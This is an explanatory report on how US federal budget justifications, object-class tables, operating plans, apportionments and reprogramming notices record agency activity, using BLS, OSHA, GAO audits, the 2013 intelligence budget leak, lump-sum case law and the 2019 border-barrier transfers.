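# Budget justifications, line-item detail and reprogramming notices as records of what US federal agencies do

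## Which documents tell Congress what an agency does with its money?

US federal agencies may spend only what Congress provides by law, and they report to Congress on that money before, during and after the year they spend it. They explain their requests in budget justifications, break down their spending in tables, file operating plans once a budget becomes law, and send notices when they intend to move money from one purpose to another. Congress uses these documents to oversee the agencies, and because the documents are produced every year in much the same form, they also serve as a running record of what the government does.

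The basic unit in that record is the appropriation account, a sum that Congress provides by law for a stated purpose and that the Treasury tracks as one unit. Most accounts hold a lump-sum appropriation, which covers several programs or kinds of expense without dividing the money among them in the statute. For example, OMB's *Appendix, Budget of the United States Government, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) proposes a single sentence for the National Eye Institute that provides $898,818,000 for work on "eye diseases and visual disorders." Any more specific information about that money has to come from another document.

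*Reporting on Agency Budget Execution* (Fiorentino 2022) follows one account through all of those documents. The report, written for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research staff, uses the Salaries and Expenses account of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) for fiscal 2020 (October 2019 through September 2020). This account is simpler than many because no money moved into or out of it that year.

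### From the request to the law

Work on a federal budget begins about 18 months before the fiscal year starts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025). Agencies usually send their requests in September, 13 months before the year starts, to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the budget for the President. OMB's examiners revise the requests, and the President then sends Congress one combined budget, due by law on the first Monday in February. With a few exceptions, the agencies' original requests stay confidential, so Congress learns what the President wants an agency to do, which may differ from what the agency first proposed.

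The fiscal 2020 budget request for BLS, which reached Congress in March 2019, was for $590 million, including $40 million to move the bureau's headquarters. BLS also expected about $99 million from a trust fund and reimbursements, so it planned on $689 million in obligations. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, such as a signed contract or salary earned, and most budget records count obligations rather than cash. The Budget Appendix, the most detailed volume of the President's budget, lists each account's obligations both by activity and by object class, which is a category of things the government buys, such as salaries, travel, contract services or equipment. OMB applies these categories "regardless of the purpose of the program", so an economist's pay falls in the same class whether the economist studies wages or rents.

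A budget justification accompanies the President's budget and explains an agency's annual request to the appropriations committees. The House and the Senate each have one appropriations committee, with 12 subcommittees that each write one of the regular annual spending bills. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Agency Justification of the President's Budget* (2022), the subcommittees' habits and instructions have shaped the contents of each agency's justification, and the documents differ a good deal from one agency to the next.

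The BLS justification divided the planned $689 million among programs, projects and activities. A program, project or activity (PPA) is a subdivision of an account, usually named in budget documents or committee tables rather than in the statute. The categories within an account can change from year to year, which makes comparisons over many years risky. In May 2019 the House committee published a report on its bill that divided the BLS money in its own way, under the heading "budget activities". The Senate committee issued no report on that bill.

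A budget request is not a forecast of what Congress will enact. For fiscal 2026, the President requested $582.4 million for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that inspects workplaces. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the Senate's bill would have provided $632.3 million. Congress enacted $629.3 million, according to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

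The act funding BLS became law on December 20, 2019, almost three months into the fiscal year. It provided $587 million, of which $27 million was for the headquarters move, available until the end of fiscal 2024, and $560 million was for the bureau's "necessary expenses", available until the end of fiscal 2020. The explanatory statement, not the act, split the $560 million among statistical programs. An explanatory statement is the text and tables that accompany a final appropriations act and show how Congress expects each account to be divided. The Congressional Record had printed this one on December 17, with a table listing the amount BLS proposed for each PPA beside the amount Congress approved. Agencies generally follow such tables, although the tables do not normally have the force of the statute.

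### From the law to the reported actuals

Before an agency can commit its appropriation, OMB must apportion the money, releasing it in portions by quarter, by activity or by both. The Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending more than Congress has provided, requires this step so that they do not run out of money before the year ends. The portions are legally binding. For fiscal 2022, OMB apportioned $702.7 million to the BLS account: $263.4 million for the first quarter, $107.4 million for the second, $193.4 million for the third and $138.5 million for the fourth. Whatever BLS left uncommitted in one quarter carried over to the next.

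That apportionment controlled when BLS could commit its money, but not how BLS divided it among its programs. OMB can go further, as it did in a fiscal 2026 apportionment for a Labor Department salaries account, shown on OpenOMB's *Salaries and Expenses* page. A footnote there tied uncommitted grant money to a spending plan that the department and OMB had agreed on. This kind of control involves the agency and the White House, but not the appropriations committees.

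The committees get a separate paper. An operating plan, or spend plan, is an agency's report to the committees, after enactment, of how it will divide its money. For fiscal 2020 BLS had to list every PPA where its intended amount differed from the explanatory statement. A newer example, the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2026 Operating Plan*, covers the whole department in eight pages. BLS takes up six activity lines in it:

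| BLS activity, fiscal 2026 | Amount (millions) |
|---|---|
| Employment and Unemployment Statistics | $252.0 |
| Labor Market Information | $68.0 |
| Prices and Cost of Living | $248.0 |
| Compensation and Working Conditions | $91.5 |
| Productivity and Technology | $12.0 |
| Executive Direction and Staff Services | $37.0 |
| Total | $708.5 |

The planned amount equals the enacted amount in each line. Six numbers give only a rough picture of a statistical bureau, and two of them cover 70 percent of its money.

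During the year, OMB publishes a budget execution report, form SF 133, built from figures that agencies submit to the Treasury. Fiorentino found that by the end of September 2020, BLS had obligated $660.0 million of the $660.6 million available to it for the year, including both the one-year appropriation and money collected from other sources, which left $515,097. It had obligated none of the $27 million for the move. The public website USAspending.gov gave a total about $2.8 million higher for the same account and date, which Fiorentino attributed to timing, later accounting adjustments or faulty data. Payments lagged behind obligations, as they usually do, and by the end of the year the Treasury had recorded net payments of $466 million from the one-year appropriation.

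The last document is a later Budget Appendix. Each edition lists "actual" obligations for the most recent completed year. The fiscal 2020 actuals appeared in the fiscal 2022 budget on May 28, 2021, 26 months after the plan of March 2019. BLS's actual obligations were $660 million, while the February 2020 edition, published during the fiscal year, had estimated $690 million.

### Three kinds of discretion

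Spending plans change after enactment as prices move, staff leave, or a new administration sets new priorities. *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023) sorts the resulting changes by the boundary the money crosses.

According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency can usually move money within a single program, project or activity (PPA) without telling Congress in advance. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could spend $100,000 less on travel and $100,000 more on software within Prices and Cost of Living, and the activity's total would stay the same.

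Reprogramming means moving money within one account to a purpose other than the one the agency told Congress about, usually from one program, project or activity (PPA) to another. In its fiscal 2026 plan, for example, the U.S. Department of Labor reported moving $100,000 from Administration and Management and $100,000 from Adjudication to Program Direction and Support, all within the same salaries account. An agency may reprogram money unless a statute restricts it, and annual appropriations acts often do so by requiring advance notice.

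A transfer moves money from one account to another and must be authorized by law. The same plan shows a transfer of $1.01 million out of the account of the office that checks whether federal contractors follow employment rules, about 1 percent of that office's $101 million. The department's transfers sum to zero, and the largest gain, $8.8 million, went to Program Direction and Support.

The first two kinds can overlap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress and issues legal decisions on their use of appropriations, defines reprogramming to include a shift from one object class to another within an appropriation. Under that definition, the swap of travel for software would also count as a reprogramming. Whether an agency must report it depends on the baseline and the notification threshold. The baseline is the document and subdivisions against which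 a reprogramming is measured. The threshold is the amount, percentage or kind of change that requires an agency to notify the appropriations committees. If the baseline lists only PPAs, a shift within a PPA does not show up as a change from the baseline, even if it meets GAO's definition of reprogramming.

### Who can read the documents

Almost everything an agency sends to Congress about its budget passes through OMB first. OMB's *Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025) requires agencies to submit justifications, spend plans and reprogramming requests for clearance at least five working days before the committees receive them, unless OMB grants an exemption.

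| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's request (Budget Appendix) | OMB, with agency material | Congress | Yes |
| Budget justification | Agency | Appropriations committees | Yes; a 2021 law requires posting online |
| Committee report | House or Senate appropriations committee | The full chamber and the agency | Yes |
| Appropriations act | Congress | Agency, OMB and Treasury | Yes |
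| Explanatory statement | Appropriations committees' leaders | Congress and the agency | Yes |
| Apportionment | OMB | Agency | Yes, since July 2022 |
| Operating plan | Agency | Appropriations committees | The Labor Department posts its plan |
| Notice of reprogramming or transfer | Agency | Appropriations committees | Generally not; the Defense Department posts its transfers |
| Budget execution report (SF 133) | OMB, from agency data | OMB, Congress and the public | Yes |
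| Reported actuals (a later Budget Appendix) | OMB, with agency data | Congress | Yes |

The apportionments are the newest addition. OMB opened its public site for them on July 13, 2022, under a law passed that March. The law was not retroactive, so the site does not include the fiscal 2020 apportionment for BLS. The site was still in use this year, when OMB (2026) approved a revised apportionment for the same BLS account on August 17, covering money Congress had provided in 2022.

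People outside the appropriations committees may not be able to see reprogramming notices, the only documents an agency writes specifically because it has departed from its plan. Riccard and Fiorentino point out that even members of Congress who are not on those committees may have less access to information on transfers. An outsider can compare the operating plan with the actuals a year or more later and see that an activity's total changed, but the reason for the change and its date may be in a letter that only the committees hold.

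### Money and work

These documents all track money, and an agency's funding can stay the same while its work changes. OSHA had $243 million for federal enforcement in every year from fiscal 2023 through fiscal 2026. Over the same years, its enforcement staff fell by about a fifth, from 1,467 full-time equivalents to a planned 1,176. The agency carried out 30,283 inspections in fiscal 2025 and set a target of 20,855 for fiscal 2026, though the actual number may differ. OSHA published the staff and inspection figures in its justification, where the committees could find them, but the enforcement line in the funding table shows only the unchanged $243 million.

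Effort here means the work an agency does on each activity, measured in staff hours or AI running time rather than dollars. In an agency staffed by people, effort and spending tend to move together, if loosely, because doing more of something usually means paying more people to do it. They could diverge much more in an AI-run agency, a hypothetical agency in which AI systems do most of the work and decide from day to day how to divide it. Such an agency might switch from one activity to another within an afternoon under the same lump sum and computing contract, so budget records, which track money, might not show the change.

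## What can a reader learn from a budget justification and its object-class table?

A budget justification usually describes an agency's work in more detail than any other document in the annual budget cycle. OSHA's justification for fiscal 2027 lists the funding, staffing and number of inspections for its federal enforcement program, and a reader can learn more from these figures together than from any one alone.

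Federal enforcement receives 39 percent of the money Congress appropriated to OSHA for fiscal 2026. Its funding has stayed level since fiscal 2023 while its staff has shrunk, so funding per full-time equivalent (FTE, one person's full-time work for a year) has risen 25 percent, from about $166,000 to $207,000. Pay raises probably explain part of the increase. The rest may have gone to contractors, equipment, travel or payments to departing staff, which the single enforcement line does not separate.

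The planned drop in inspections from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026 is 31 percent, but the count does not measure how long inspectors stay at a workplace or how much they find. A morning at a building site and a months-long investigation of a refinery explosion could each count as one inspection.

### The parts of an account's entry

The justification builds on the agency's entries in the Budget Appendix. Each account's entry has five main parts, according to the Congressional Research Service:

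| Part | Contents | What it reveals about activity |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations language | Proposed wording of the law | The purposes the money may serve |
| Program and financing schedule | Obligations by activity, and where the money comes from | How the agency divides its money among its activities |
| Object classification schedule | Obligations by type of purchase | Whether the agency works through staff, contractors or grants |
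| Employment summary | Number of FTEs | The size of the workforce |
| Narrative statement | Description of the program and its performance | What the agency intends to do, in its own words |

OMB's *Circular No. A–11* (2025), the manual agencies follow to prepare their budgets, requires a program and financing schedule for every account. Like the object classification schedule, it has three columns: actual amounts for the last completed year, enacted amounts for the current year and the President's proposal for the next. The rows vary by agency, and OMB must approve the structure of activity lines in advance, by October 1. If an agency merges two activities into one line, a reader can no longer see money move between them.

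The justification gives more detail than these schedules. OMB requires agencies to describe their activities and proposals at the PPA level, and either to include a performance plan or to write the whole justification as one. Agencies must also list recommendations from GAO and their own inspectors general that they have not carried out after a year or more, with the status of each. This list is useful because GAO and the inspectors general, rather than program managers, decided what would go on it.

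In the narrative, agencies often concentrate on proposed increases and decreases in spending, so a program with level funding may get little explanation even when its work has changed.

Some of the most useful information about changes in work goes to OMB instead of Congress. OMB's *Basic Justification Materials* (2025) sets the rules for the justification that each agency sends OMB with its original request. The agency must use its expected workload to justify significant changes in staffing. It should also identify any reorganization or redesign of its work that saves money and results from investment in information technology. OMB may also ask for workload analyses, unit costs and productivity trends. If an agency replaced clerks with software, it would probably have to explain the change in these materials. But OMB's rules generally keep the materials inside the executive branch, and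 the public justification may repeat little of their content.

### What object classes measure

Section 83 of the circular sets out the object classes. OMB uses 34 codes for direct obligations, which agencies finance from their own appropriations. The codes fall into five groups: personnel, contractual services and supplies, capital assets, grants and fixed charges, and other. OMB's *Object Class Analysis*, which accompanies the President's budget, gives each major agency's total for each code. The table below lists some of the main codes, with government-wide amounts from the fiscal 2026 edition. The descriptions of the contract classes follow GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2008).

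| Code | Object class | What it covers | Fiscal 2024 actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 | Full-time permanent | Pay of permanent civilian staff | $202.9 |
| 12.1 | Civilian personnel benefits | Costs such as health insurance and retirement contributions | $112.3 |
| 21.0 | Travel and transportation of persons | Fares, lodging and similar costs | $20.7 |
| 25.1 | Advisory and assistance services | Management support, studies and engineering help | $77.2 |
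| 25.2 | Other services from non-federal sources | Contract services that fit no other class | $198.1 |
| 25.3 | Other goods and services from federal sources | Purchases from other agencies | $123.8 |
| 25.5 | Research and development contracts | Basic and applied research, and development | $127.8 |
| 25.7 | Operation and maintenance of equipment | Repair, storage and the running of IT systems | $65.1 |
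| 31.0 | Equipment | Machines, vehicles, computers and the like | $171.3 |
| 41.0 | Grants, subsidies and contributions | Money for states, universities and others | $2,500.9 |

An object class describes what the agency first pays for, whatever it ends up with. In the Department of Defense's example, wages an agency pays its own employee to construct a building count as personnel compensation, while the price of a building it buys counts as acquisition of assets. The object-class tables look quite different in the two cases, even though the agency gets a building in both.

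Object classes are useful for seeing how an organization gets its work done. In fiscal 2024, pay and benefits made up 47 percent of the federal courts' obligations. For the government as a whole the share was 9 percent, because most federal money goes out as grants, insurance payments and interest. The classes show much less about what the work is, because they don't record the purpose of the spending.

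When one agency pays another to do work, the buyer reports a direct obligation and the agency doing the work reports a reimbursable one. OMB's volume puts all reimbursable obligations, including those for customers outside the government, on a single line. That line came to $710.9 billion in fiscal 2024, and a reader cannot tell from it how much went to staff, contractors or computers.

### A move from salaries to contracts

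Suppose that an agency with 500 employees and a $100 million lump sum replaces 60 of those employees with a contractor. The amounts here are invented, but the classes are real:

| Object class | Before (millions) | After (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1 Full-time permanent | $60.0 | $52.8 |
| 12.1 Civilian personnel benefits | $20.0 | $17.6 |
| 25.2 Other services from non-federal sources | $8.0 | $17.6 |
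| All other classes | $12.0 | $12.0 |
| Total | $100.0 | $100.0 |

The object-class table would show $9.6 million moving from payroll to outside services, and the employment summary would show staff falling from 500 to 440. The program and financing schedule might not change if a contractor took over work within the same activity.

The reader would still not know whether the contractor did the same work as the 60 employees, or how many people, if any, it used. Because the schedule covers the whole account, the reader also could not tell which activity had lost staff. The timing could also mislead, because an agency obligates salaries as employees earn them but may obligate a year's worth of services on the day it signs a contract. A contract signed in September could pay for work done mostly in the next fiscal year.

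Real tables are harder to interpret. Between the 2025 and 2026 estimates in OMB's volume, pay for permanent civilian staff falls by $13.1 billion, or 6 percent, while contractual services and supplies rise by $37.4 billion, or 4 percent. These totals don't show that contractors are replacing staff, because the two contract classes closest to office work also fall, advisory services by $3.9 billion and other services by $6.1 billion. The largest increase in the group is $24.3 billion for research and development contracts.

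Public spending data can fill some of the gaps. Under the DATA Act of 2014, agencies submit budget records to USAspending.gov that include both an object class and a program activity, so a reader can look for what each activity bought. The site also has a short description of each contract and grant, but these descriptions are often poor. GAO's *2019 Data Quality Review* (2019) estimated from a random sample of summer 2018 records that 24 to 35 percent of them did not match the agency's records or did not meet the standard, which calls for a brief description of the award's purpose. For most of the Department of Education's grants and other assistance in the sample, the description was "unknown title". One Defense Department entry, for a medical supply item, read "4542874050!TRBO REGION 1".

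The Defense Department's file linking budgets to contracts was also incomplete. It covered just under 2 percent of the $117 billion in obligations that the department reported for the quarter, because only six of the department's 18 accounting systems had supplied data. The department was working to add the others.

### How accurately agencies code their purchases

Agencies have had trouble for decades distinguishing class 25.1, advisory services, from the other contract classes, especially 25.2, the miscellaneous class. Congress wanted a separate count of agency spending on consultants, and GAO has repeatedly checked whether Congress was getting one.

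For its 2008 report, GAO read 334 randomly selected files on contract actions that 10 agencies had labeled as advisory services. The label was wrong in 59 files (18 percent). The error rate was 54 percent at Customs and Border Protection, and GAO found no errors at three of the agencies. The mislabeled purchases included telecommunications cabling, the upkeep of a fitness center and food at a detention center.

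The problem was probably worse across the government, because GAO could test only agencies that could produce a list of their advisory contracts. The Army and the Departments of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and Veterans Affairs could not produce one. HUD's budget staff put all the department's contract obligations in the advisory class, and HUD officials could not explain the $400 million it had reported for fiscal 2006. Veterans Affairs officials did not know where their department's figures came from. The Air Force had adjusted the previous year's number to avoid collecting new data by hand.

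Agencies with better records still followed different rules. The Internal Revenue Service counted an entire contract if most of it was for advice, while the Naval Sea Systems Command counted only the labor costs. GAO called the resulting figures "inaccurate to the point of being meaningless." Officials at the agencies and at OMB all said they did not use the totals.

Ten years earlier, GAO had found errors in the opposite direction. For *DOD Consulting Services* (1998), GAO reviewed 21 contract actions that an Army laboratory had coded as "other services". Sixteen belonged in a different class, and 11 of those were for advisory services. GAO chose the contracts by judgment and not at random, so they do not give an error rate for the Army. Defense Department officials explained that staff might prefer "other services" because contracts labeled as advisory received closer scrutiny, and Congress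 had cut the department's money for them by $102.3 million one year and $300 million the next.

These findings make recent figures hard to interpret. In OMB's fiscal 2026 volume, advisory services fall 18 percent, from $77.2 billion in 2024 to an estimated $63.3 billion in 2026, while other services rise 29 percent, from $198.1 billion to $255.8 billion. A reader cannot tell from the table whether agencies are buying less advice or giving some of the same contracts a different code.

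GAO's 2019 review was more favorable. GAO checked six kinds of information, including the object class, in 97 budget records and found that each was wrong or missing less than 10 percent of the time. However, it largely compared the published data with the agencies' own records, so a record could still pass if an agency gave a contract the wrong code in its books and published the same code. In 2008, by contrast, GAO had looked at what the contracts were for.

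Some of the errors come from carelessness or old accounting systems, but others are hard to avoid because many purchases could reasonably go in more than one class. An AI service, for instance, might count as advice, equipment maintenance or something else.

### Plans, arguments and late figures

Even when the coding is right, two of the three columns in an object-class table are estimates. In OMB's fiscal 2026 volume, only the 2024 figures are actual. According to a note at the front, the detailed estimates for 2025 and 2026, including those for staffing, "may not reflect all of the management and administrative actions underway or planned" in agencies.

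That warning mattered more than usual in 2025, when the administration was cutting the federal workforce. Yet the volume shows pay for permanent civilian staff rising by 3 percent from 2024 to 2025, to $209.5 billion. OMB based the 2025 figures on the appropriations Congress had provided for that year, so they may be a poor guide to how many people still worked at an agency by year's end. A reader who wants to know what happened has to wait for a later edition, which took more than two years for BLS in fiscal 2020.

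The justification is also an argument for the President's request. OMB expects agencies to support the President's budget decisions. When agency officials testify, they must give "frank and complete answers to all questions", but they may not reveal what the agency first asked OMB for, and they should avoid volunteering personal opinions that conflict with the President's program. An agency that expects a cut to damage its work is therefore unlikely to say so in its justification. The staff and workload figures are often more useful than the narrative around them because a reader can check them against the next year's figures.

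### Defense research and civilian salaries

The amount of detail also depends on the kind of work. The Defense Department divides its research and development budget into hundreds of program elements, and each unclassified element has its own pages in the department's justification books. These pages describe the element's mission, list its projects, and give the work done on each project in the previous year and planned for the next, with dollar amounts, so a reader can follow a single radar or missile project for years. For many projects in the later stages of development, further pages name the contractors or government laboratories involved and give a schedule.

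Civilian salaries-and-expenses accounts seldom have anything comparable. The six lines for BLS in the Labor Department's fiscal 2026 operating plan average $118 million each. For some accounts, even the legally binding controls do not divide the money. OMB's appropriation for fiscal 2025 was $129 million, and the apportionment on OpenOMB's *Office of Management and Budget* page puts all of it on one line, with another $15 million in expected reimbursements.

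Part of the difference comes from what the money buys. A weapons project usually has its own contracts, milestones and end date, so the department can describe it on its own page with little extra work. An economist or a budget examiner may work on several subjects in a day, and the agency would have to track the time spent on each before it could report it.

### The intelligence budget leaked in 2013

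A good justification can reveal a great deal about operations. The best evidence is the top-secret fiscal 2013 justification for the National Intelligence Program, which *The Washington Post* obtained from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, and reported on in August 2013. The 178-page summary covered 16 spy agencies with 107,035 employees and a budget of $52.6 billion. The government had released the overall total each year since 2007, but had not disclosed how the agencies used the money.

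The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had requested $14.7 billion, far more than outsiders had estimated and nearly 50 percent more than the National Security Agency (NSA), which people had long assumed was the largest intelligence agency. The justification also divided money and staff by mission. Counterterrorism took a third of the spending but only a quarter of the workforce, a difference that a table of dollars alone would not show.

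Other parts of the document came closer to describing operations. The CIA and the NSA had begun aggressive new efforts to break into foreign computer networks to steal information or sabotage enemy systems. The NSA planned to investigate at least 4,000 possible insider threats in 2013. Counterintelligence work focused on China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Israel. The agencies had five "critical" gaps in their knowledge of North Korea's nuclear and missile programs. They wrote the document for a small group of cleared readers, which may be why they were so open about their failures.

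The Pew Research Center summarized the same budget by type of work. Nearly half of it, $25.3 billion, was for collecting data, and more than $14 billion was for management, facilities and support. Data processing and analysis each received more than $6 billion. An object-class table would have shown how much the agencies spent on salaries, contracts and equipment, but a reader could not have used it to work out how much went to any of these types of work.

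James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, said the budgets were classified because they could help foreign intelligence services "discern our top national priorities, capabilities and sources and methods". The *Post* evidently agreed in part, since it published only summary tables and charts and withheld about 90 percent of the document, according to *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post*, a post by the Federation of American Scientists, a research organization that follows government secrecy.

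The document was still a request. The administration had sent it to the intelligence committees in February 2012, eight months before the fiscal year began, and Congress may have changed the amounts. The 4,000 investigations were also only planned, and a reader would need a later document to find out how many the NSA carried out.

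## Does the detail beneath a lump sum bind the agency?

A budget justification may describe an agency's plans project by project, and an explanatory statement may divide its appropriation line by line, but neither document is a law. Whether the agency must follow the detail depends on the wording of the appropriations act:

1. If the act itself sets an amount, a limit or a condition, the agency must obey it.
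2. If the act makes a table in another document binding, the agency must follow that table too.
3. If the act does neither, the agency may divide the lump sum differently, as long as it keeps to the purposes of the appropriation and gives any notice the law requires.

Under the Constitution, a bill can become law only after both houses of Congress pass it in the same form and present it to the President. Stiff (2021), in *Regular Appropriations Acts*, points out that the houses do not vote on committee reports or explanatory statements, so instructions in them lack the force of law even when the committees phrase them as commands.

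Courts have applied the rule to specific instructions. For fiscal 2013, Congress gave the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) $500,000 to review how it had carried out the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. In the explanatory statement, the committees also told the FBI to consider new evidence about the attacks and to report its findings to them. A group that believed the FBI had ignored some evidence sued and lost. The court found that the act paid for a review but did not require a report.

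For fiscal 2014, the committees told the Labor Department to give "due consideration" to contractors with good records when it renewed contracts for Job Corps, a training program for young people. The department reserved one contract for small businesses, which shut out the company that held it. A court dismissed the company's suit because the act did not specify how the department should choose its contractors.

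### The Navy's fighter and the Indian Children's Program

GAO set out the rule in a 1975 decision, 55 Comp. Gen. 307. Congress had given the Navy money for a new fighter as part of a lump sum for research and development. The House and Senate negotiators wrote in their conference report that the Navy should adapt whichever fighter the Air Force selected so that it could fly from aircraft carriers. The Air Force selected the F-16, but the Navy chose a McDonnell Douglas design, later the F/A-18, that was based on the F-16's losing rival. LTV Aerospace, which had offered the Navy versions of the F-16, protested that the Navy could not use the money this way.

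GAO disagreed, reasoning that when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restricting it in the statute, "a clear inference arises" that Congress does not intend to impose legally binding restrictions. GAO also warned that ignoring the committees' wishes would strain an agency's relations with Congress.

The Supreme Court took the same view in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service received a lump sum each year to care for American Indians and Alaska Natives. In 1978 it set aside about $292,000 for a pilot project in Albuquerque, New Mexico, which became the Indian Children's Program. A staff of 11 to 16 visited Native communities in the Southwest each month to diagnose and treat children with physical, mental and emotional disabilities.

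Congress never provided money expressly for the program, but it knew about the work. The Service mentioned the program in its budget submissions and testimony year after year, and in 1982 the House Appropriations Committee wrote that it was "pleased to hear of" its "continued success". In August 1985, when the program was serving 426 children, the Service stopped the clinical visits and reassigned the staff as consultants to its programs nationwide.

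Families sued, and two lower courts ruled for them. The appeals court relied partly on the many references to the program in the records of the annual appropriations acts. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that what the Service had told Congress about the program did not create a legal duty to continue it. The point of a lump sum, the Court wrote, is "to give an agency the capacity to adapt to changing circumstances". The Court also noted that Congress had written other limits on the Service's money into statutes, including a ban on certain new leases, so Congress knew how to restrict the agency when it wanted to.

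The Court decided more than whether the budget record bound the Service. It held that courts generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum, even for reasonableness. The agency must still obey any limits set by statute, and the Court left open the families' constitutional claims.

The legal scholar Matthew Lawrence argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that this part of the decision rests on a fiction. The Court had said that courts traditionally left the allocation of lump sums to agencies. Lawrence found no such tradition in earlier cases, but he found cases in which courts had reviewed spending decisions. The government's lawyer had first raised the idea in the closing minutes of oral argument. Lawrence found that tribes had brought 37 percent of the published cases in which courts applied the doctrine, and prisoners another 15 percent.

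If courts accepted Lawrence's argument, an agency might have to give a defensible reason for dropping a program, but it would still not have to spend its money the way its budget justification had described. The Service's decision also shows how much an agency can change its work without changing what it buys, since the same small staff went from treating children to advising other programs.

### How a table becomes law

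Congress can bind an agency to a table without copying the table into the act. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The practice dates back to at least 1607, when an English court gave effect to a will that left someone the annual rents listed in other papers, even though those papers did not meet the formal requirements for a will.

GAO applied the idea to appropriations in 2008, when it examined seven provisions of that year's consolidated appropriations act that referred to amounts or conditions in the explanatory statement. It concluded that these provisions bound the agencies because Congress had clearly meant to incorporate the material, which already existed when the act became law and was publicly available in the Congressional Record. The Justice Department took a similar position in a 2019 court brief, saying that the Energy Department "may not use appropriated funds" for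 activities missing from a table that Congress had incorporated.

The exact wording matters a great deal, because many appropriations acts mention the explanatory statement without making it binding:

| What Congress writes | Example | Must the agency follow the detail? |
|---|---|---|
| An amount in the act | $500,000 for the FBI's review | Yes |
| A clause requiring agencies to follow a table | In the fiscal 2020 defense act, certain items must follow the tables "as if the tables were included in the text of this Act" | Yes, for the items the clause covers |
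| A clause about the status of the explanatory statement | The statement has the same effect "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference" | Probably not, if this is the only clause |
| A table or instruction outside the act | "Due consideration" for Job Corps contractors | No |

Congress has used the clause in the third row since the 2008 act whenever the two houses settle their differences without a conference committee. As Stiff explains, the clause only gives the statement the same standing as statements from a conference committee, and those do not bind agencies either. A court may still give the statement extra weight when interpreting an unclear passage in the act.

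Even the binding clause in the 2020 defense act covered only programs that had received more than the President requested, to keep the department from spending the extra money on something else. Some foreign-aid acts have gone further and required agencies to spend certain appropriations in the amounts shown in the tables.

No court appears to have decided directly whether Congress may control spending in this way. In the closest case, a district court treated a federal rule on milk prices as part of an appropriations act that referred to it, and the appeals court upheld the result for a different reason. But GAO and the Justice Department agree on the main point, and an agency that ignored an incorporated table would have little support.

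### Committee approval after *Chadha*

Congress sometimes writes into an act that an agency needs the appropriations committees' approval before it moves money. The executive branch treats even this statutory requirement as only a duty to notify the committees.

The reason is the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the United States. The House of Representatives reversed their decision by resolution, under a law that let either house do so alone. The Court struck down that power, holding that Congress could change a person's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the President.

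A committee veto over an agency's spending has the same problem, since a committee is only part of one house. A requirement to notify the committee does not, because it gives the committee no legal power to stop the agency's plan. When President Obama signed the fiscal 2009 omnibus spending act, he said that agencies would notify the committees whose approval the act required, but that spending decisions would not depend on that approval.

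The Justice Department relied on similar reasoning in 2018. A law on public buildings allows appropriations for larger projects only if certain committees have approved the projects. The department read this as a rule for how Congress should appropriate money, not as a limit on what agencies could do with it afterward. It argued that any other reading might make the law an unconstitutional veto.

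In practice, agencies still ask the committees before departing from the detail. Louis Fisher, a separation-of-powers specialist who spent decades at the Congressional Research Service, has described these informal arrangements as "keep the faith" understandings. An agency usually honors them because it has to return every year to the same committees, which can cut its budget or replace its lump sum with narrow line items.

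In 1984, for example, Congress capped spending on some NASA programs but allowed the agency to exceed the caps with the committees' approval. President Reagan objected to the approval requirement, citing *Chadha*. The House committee replied that it could remove both the requirement and the permission to exceed the caps, so NASA would need a new law for every increase. NASA's administrator then offered to keep seeking the committees' approval informally. The arrangement had no legal force, but it gave NASA more freedom than a strict reading of the law would have.

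The Defense Department has had a similar arrangement for decades. Its own financial regulation requires written approval from the defense committees for certain movements of money. McGarry (2020), in *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*, counted 2,233 published actions from fiscal 1999 through fiscal 2019, excluding smaller ones the department reports only in aggregate. The department sought the committees' prior approval for 581 of the 2,233.

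### The border-barrier transfers

In 2019 the Defense Department stopped following this practice for a politically important project, the barriers on the Mexican border. The administration had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for them and received $1.375 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority to Repurpose Funds for Border Barrier Construction* (2019). The department then moved $2.5 billion of its own money in two steps to build barriers as support for counterdrug work. It took another $3.6 billion from military construction under separate emergency powers.

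The department told the committees about the $2.5 billion in transfers but did not ask for their approval, although McGarry found that the transfers met the department's own criteria for needing it. On March 26, 2019, the chairmen of the House Armed Services Committee and the House defense appropriations subcommittee wrote to the department's comptroller to deny what they called a "request," but the department went ahead with the transfers. A spokesman said that the department asks for approval "as a matter of comity, not because it is required by law."

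The chairmen's letters therefore had no legal effect, but the department still needed a law that allowed the transfers, because it was moving money between accounts. It relied on a section of the annual defense appropriations act that allows transfers to higher-priority items for unforeseen military requirements, as long as Congress has not denied money for the item. Opponents argued that the need for barriers was not unforeseen and that Congress had refused most of the money. Members of Congress asked GAO whether the transfer was legal. GAO's *Department of Defense—Availability of Appropriations for Border Fence Construction* (2019) concluded that it was consistent with the department's authority, as GAO noted again in a second decision on border barriers in 2021.

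The courts never settled whether the transfers were legal. Injunctions held up about $1.2 billion of the $2.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Funding for Southwest Border Barriers*, until the Supreme Court lifted them in July 2019. A federal appeals court ruled against the transfers in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that judgment in July 2021, after a new administration had stopped construction.

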